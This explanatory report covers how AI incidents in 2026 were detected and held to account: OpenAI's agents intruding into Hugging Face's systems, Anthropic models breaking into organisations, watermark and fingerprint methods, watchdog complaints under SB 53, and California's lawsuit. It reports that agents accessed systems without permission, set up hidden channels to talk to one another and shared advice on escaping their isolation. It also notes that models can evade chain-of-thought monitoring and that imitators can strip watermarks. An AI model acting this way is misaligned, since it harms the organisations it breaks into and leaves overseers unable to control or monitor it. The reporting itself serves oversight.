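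### Who detected the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face detected the attack because its own systems were the target. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs most of the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August:

- **11–13 July 2026:** OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help.
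- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI.
- **19 July:** OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems and began to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were responsible.

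OpenAI announced this the next day. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, but OpenAI identified the source about a week after the intrusion ended. METR's researchers later used records that only OpenAI held to work out how many agents took part. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might eventually have traced the agents, but it would have had to search worldwide for their operator.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in one of its internal systems. Staff deleted messages that the agents had been leaving for one another and fixed the weakness the agents had used. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI didn't connect any of this to Hugging Face for another 12 days, by which time Hugging Face, the victim, already knew about the violation.

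California law probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. KQED says the term covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and concludes that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be less clear, because OpenAI later traced the agents' behaviour to training runs that began in May. But nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

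### Incidents that the victims did not report

Victims are usually worse monitors than the Hugging Face case suggests. In June 2026, a month before that attack, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to California's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Australian government learned of this from OpenAI months later.

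On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic made the intrusions public, not the three organisations, and by then Hugging Face's disclosure had given every AI company a reason to search its own records. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found its AI systems getting into places they shouldn't have.

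Many victims are poorly placed to notice a violation. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions there, but a few unusual requests to a government website are much harder to tell apart from ordinary traffic. An organisation that does notice may prefer to stay quiet, because a breach embarrasses it in front of its customers.

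Bystanders sometimes find what neither side has reported. In early September, researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI's agents had used an old German wiki to communicate. The agents posted about 18,000 messages in roughly six weeks, including advice on getting around the isolation they were supposed to work in, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI could not keep outsiders from reading the messages because they were on somebody else's website. The researchers could not have found them if the agents had used only OpenAI's internal systems.

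### Recognising a copied model

An AI developer can be the victim if somebody steals its model weights or imitates its model. Imitation, or distillation, means asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. A developer that suspects either can look for fingerprints, watermarks or unusual patterns of questions.

A fingerprint is behaviour that identifies a particular model. The developer can plant one by training its model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, then try the prompt on a suspected copy. If an unrelated model had an independent 1% chance of giving each odd answer, its chance of matching on five prompts would be one in 10 billion. Anyone who knows the prompts and can use the suspect service can make this check. Planted fingerprints work best for detecting stolen weights, because a model trained only to imitate another's ordinary answers may never learn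 the secret ones. They can survive a lot of further training. But Nasery and colleagues showed in 2025 that a thief who expects fingerprints can defeat many of the published designs and still have a useful model.

Models also have natural fingerprints in how they phrase things. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a tool that used only eight questions to distinguish among 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. But if a similar tool wrongly flagged 5% of honest services, checking 1,000 of them would produce 50 false accusations. The name a model gives itself is even weaker evidence. Many of ChatGPT's answers are posted online, so a model trained on ordinary web pages may call itself ChatGPT.

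A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's answers. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, "green" and "red", and the developer makes the model slightly prefer green ones. Ordinary text is about half green. To test a text of n words, the developer calculates

z = (number of green words − n/2) ÷ (√n/2),

which measures how far the count is from half, compared with the variation expected by chance. In 200 words, chance would give about 100 green ones. If there are 130, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance only about once in 90,000 texts.

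A model trained on watermarked answers picks up a fainter version of the pattern. If 51% of its words are green, the developer needs about 45,000 words to reach the same confidence, which are easy to collect from a public service. In 2024, Sander and colleagues found that they could detect such training with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm when only 5% of the training text carried a watermark. Only someone with the key can run the test, so an outsider has to trust the developer or persuade it to share the key. In 2025, Pan and colleagues showed that an imitator can remove the inherited watermark, for example by rewording the answers before training on them.

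Patterns in the questions sent to a model can reveal imitation while it is happening, but only the developer or a company that resells the model can see them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern appears only when someone compares many accounts, just as the total computing power of a customer who rents chips from several cloud providers appears only when someone combines the providers' records. Anthropic has not published a false alarm rate for this method, and outsiders can't check its accusation without seeing the accounts.

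The error rates for fingerprints and watermarks come from experiments where the researchers knew each model's history. Real imitators may mix answers from several models and add their own data, so the methods will probably do worse against them. Methods that query the suspected copy cannot detect a stolen model that the thief uses only in private.

### The Midas Project's complaints

Watchdog groups can compare what a company promised with what it later published. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made this more worthwhile by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they will prevent catastrophes, and to follow it. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. However, only the state's attorney general can sue to collect fines for violations.

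The Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, made its first complaint under the law within weeks. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the report published with the model, OpenAI treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI's safety framework at the time required special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project compared the two documents and found no evidence that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

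OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point. It had clarified the meaning in the report on the new model, in a way that exempted that model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

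The two sides also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Outsiders could judge the dispute about wording, but to settle the dispute about autonomy they would have needed much better access to the model and to OpenAI's tests.

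In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no risk tiers from this framework for any of its three major releases since May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI had rated them under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no separate category for loss of control.

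OpenAI again denied any violation. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the new document as a way to apply relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties.

The text of the new framework partly supports each side. OpenAI states that it reviews the risk tiers for each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and that it documents the results in a report on each model, so a reader could reasonably expect to find the tiers in that report. But OpenAI never plainly promises to publish a tier for every model. It commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", has defined none for manipulation, and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The complaint is therefore stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's openness than as proof that the company broke the law.

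The missing tier for loss of control still matters, because an outsider can see that the second tier might apply but not whether OpenAI considered it or what safeguards would have followed. OpenAI places a model in that tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. In the documentation for Astra, OpenAI reported that such models could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions, though mostly when testers had told them to. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules.

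This work can be expensive for a small group. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaigners. Encode, which had supported SB 53, received a similar subpoena. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI said it was looking for links to competitors as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Both groups denied that Musk was behind them. Whatever the purpose, a former employee who learns that OpenAI may obtain such messages has a reason not to write to a watchdog.

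### What public commitments make checkable

Outsiders can check a company's behaviour against its published commitments only where that behaviour is also public.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Its wording, and whether the company changed it | Whether staff follow it |
| Publish a report on each new model | When it appeared, and which risks and tests it covers | Tests the company left out, and the full results |
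| Add safeguards above a danger threshold | Whether the company claims to have added them | Whether they were on, and whether the company judged the threshold correctly |
| Report critical incidents to the state | Yearly anonymous totals, from 2027 | Incidents outside the legal definition, or that the company never noticed |

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see these.

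The law lets each company write its own framework, which gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A watchdog can easily check a precise promise, such as "we will publish a risk tier for every model", and the company could be fined for breaking it. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying a few items that every report must include, such as the threshold each model reached and the evidence for that decision. Watchdogs could then spot a missing item without arguing over what the framework means.

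### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state claims that this conduct violated its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim rests on the duty to follow a safety framework.

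California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company far more than the penalties.

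The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI counted these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the count may omit others that nobody at OpenAI noticed.

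Unlike victims and watchdogs, the attorney general can subpoena documents, but he did not get a full account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state described the response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so the state is now looking for insiders too.

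OpenAI says it has cooperated with the state and has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

Pusateri's objection has some merit. California built part of its case on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. The state would have had much less to use against a developer that looked less carefully or kept its findings to itself, so other companies may conclude that it is safer not to disclose. Silence would be riskier than disclosure if the law required companies to report every loss of control that reaches someone else's systems, and penalized concealing one much more heavily than having one.
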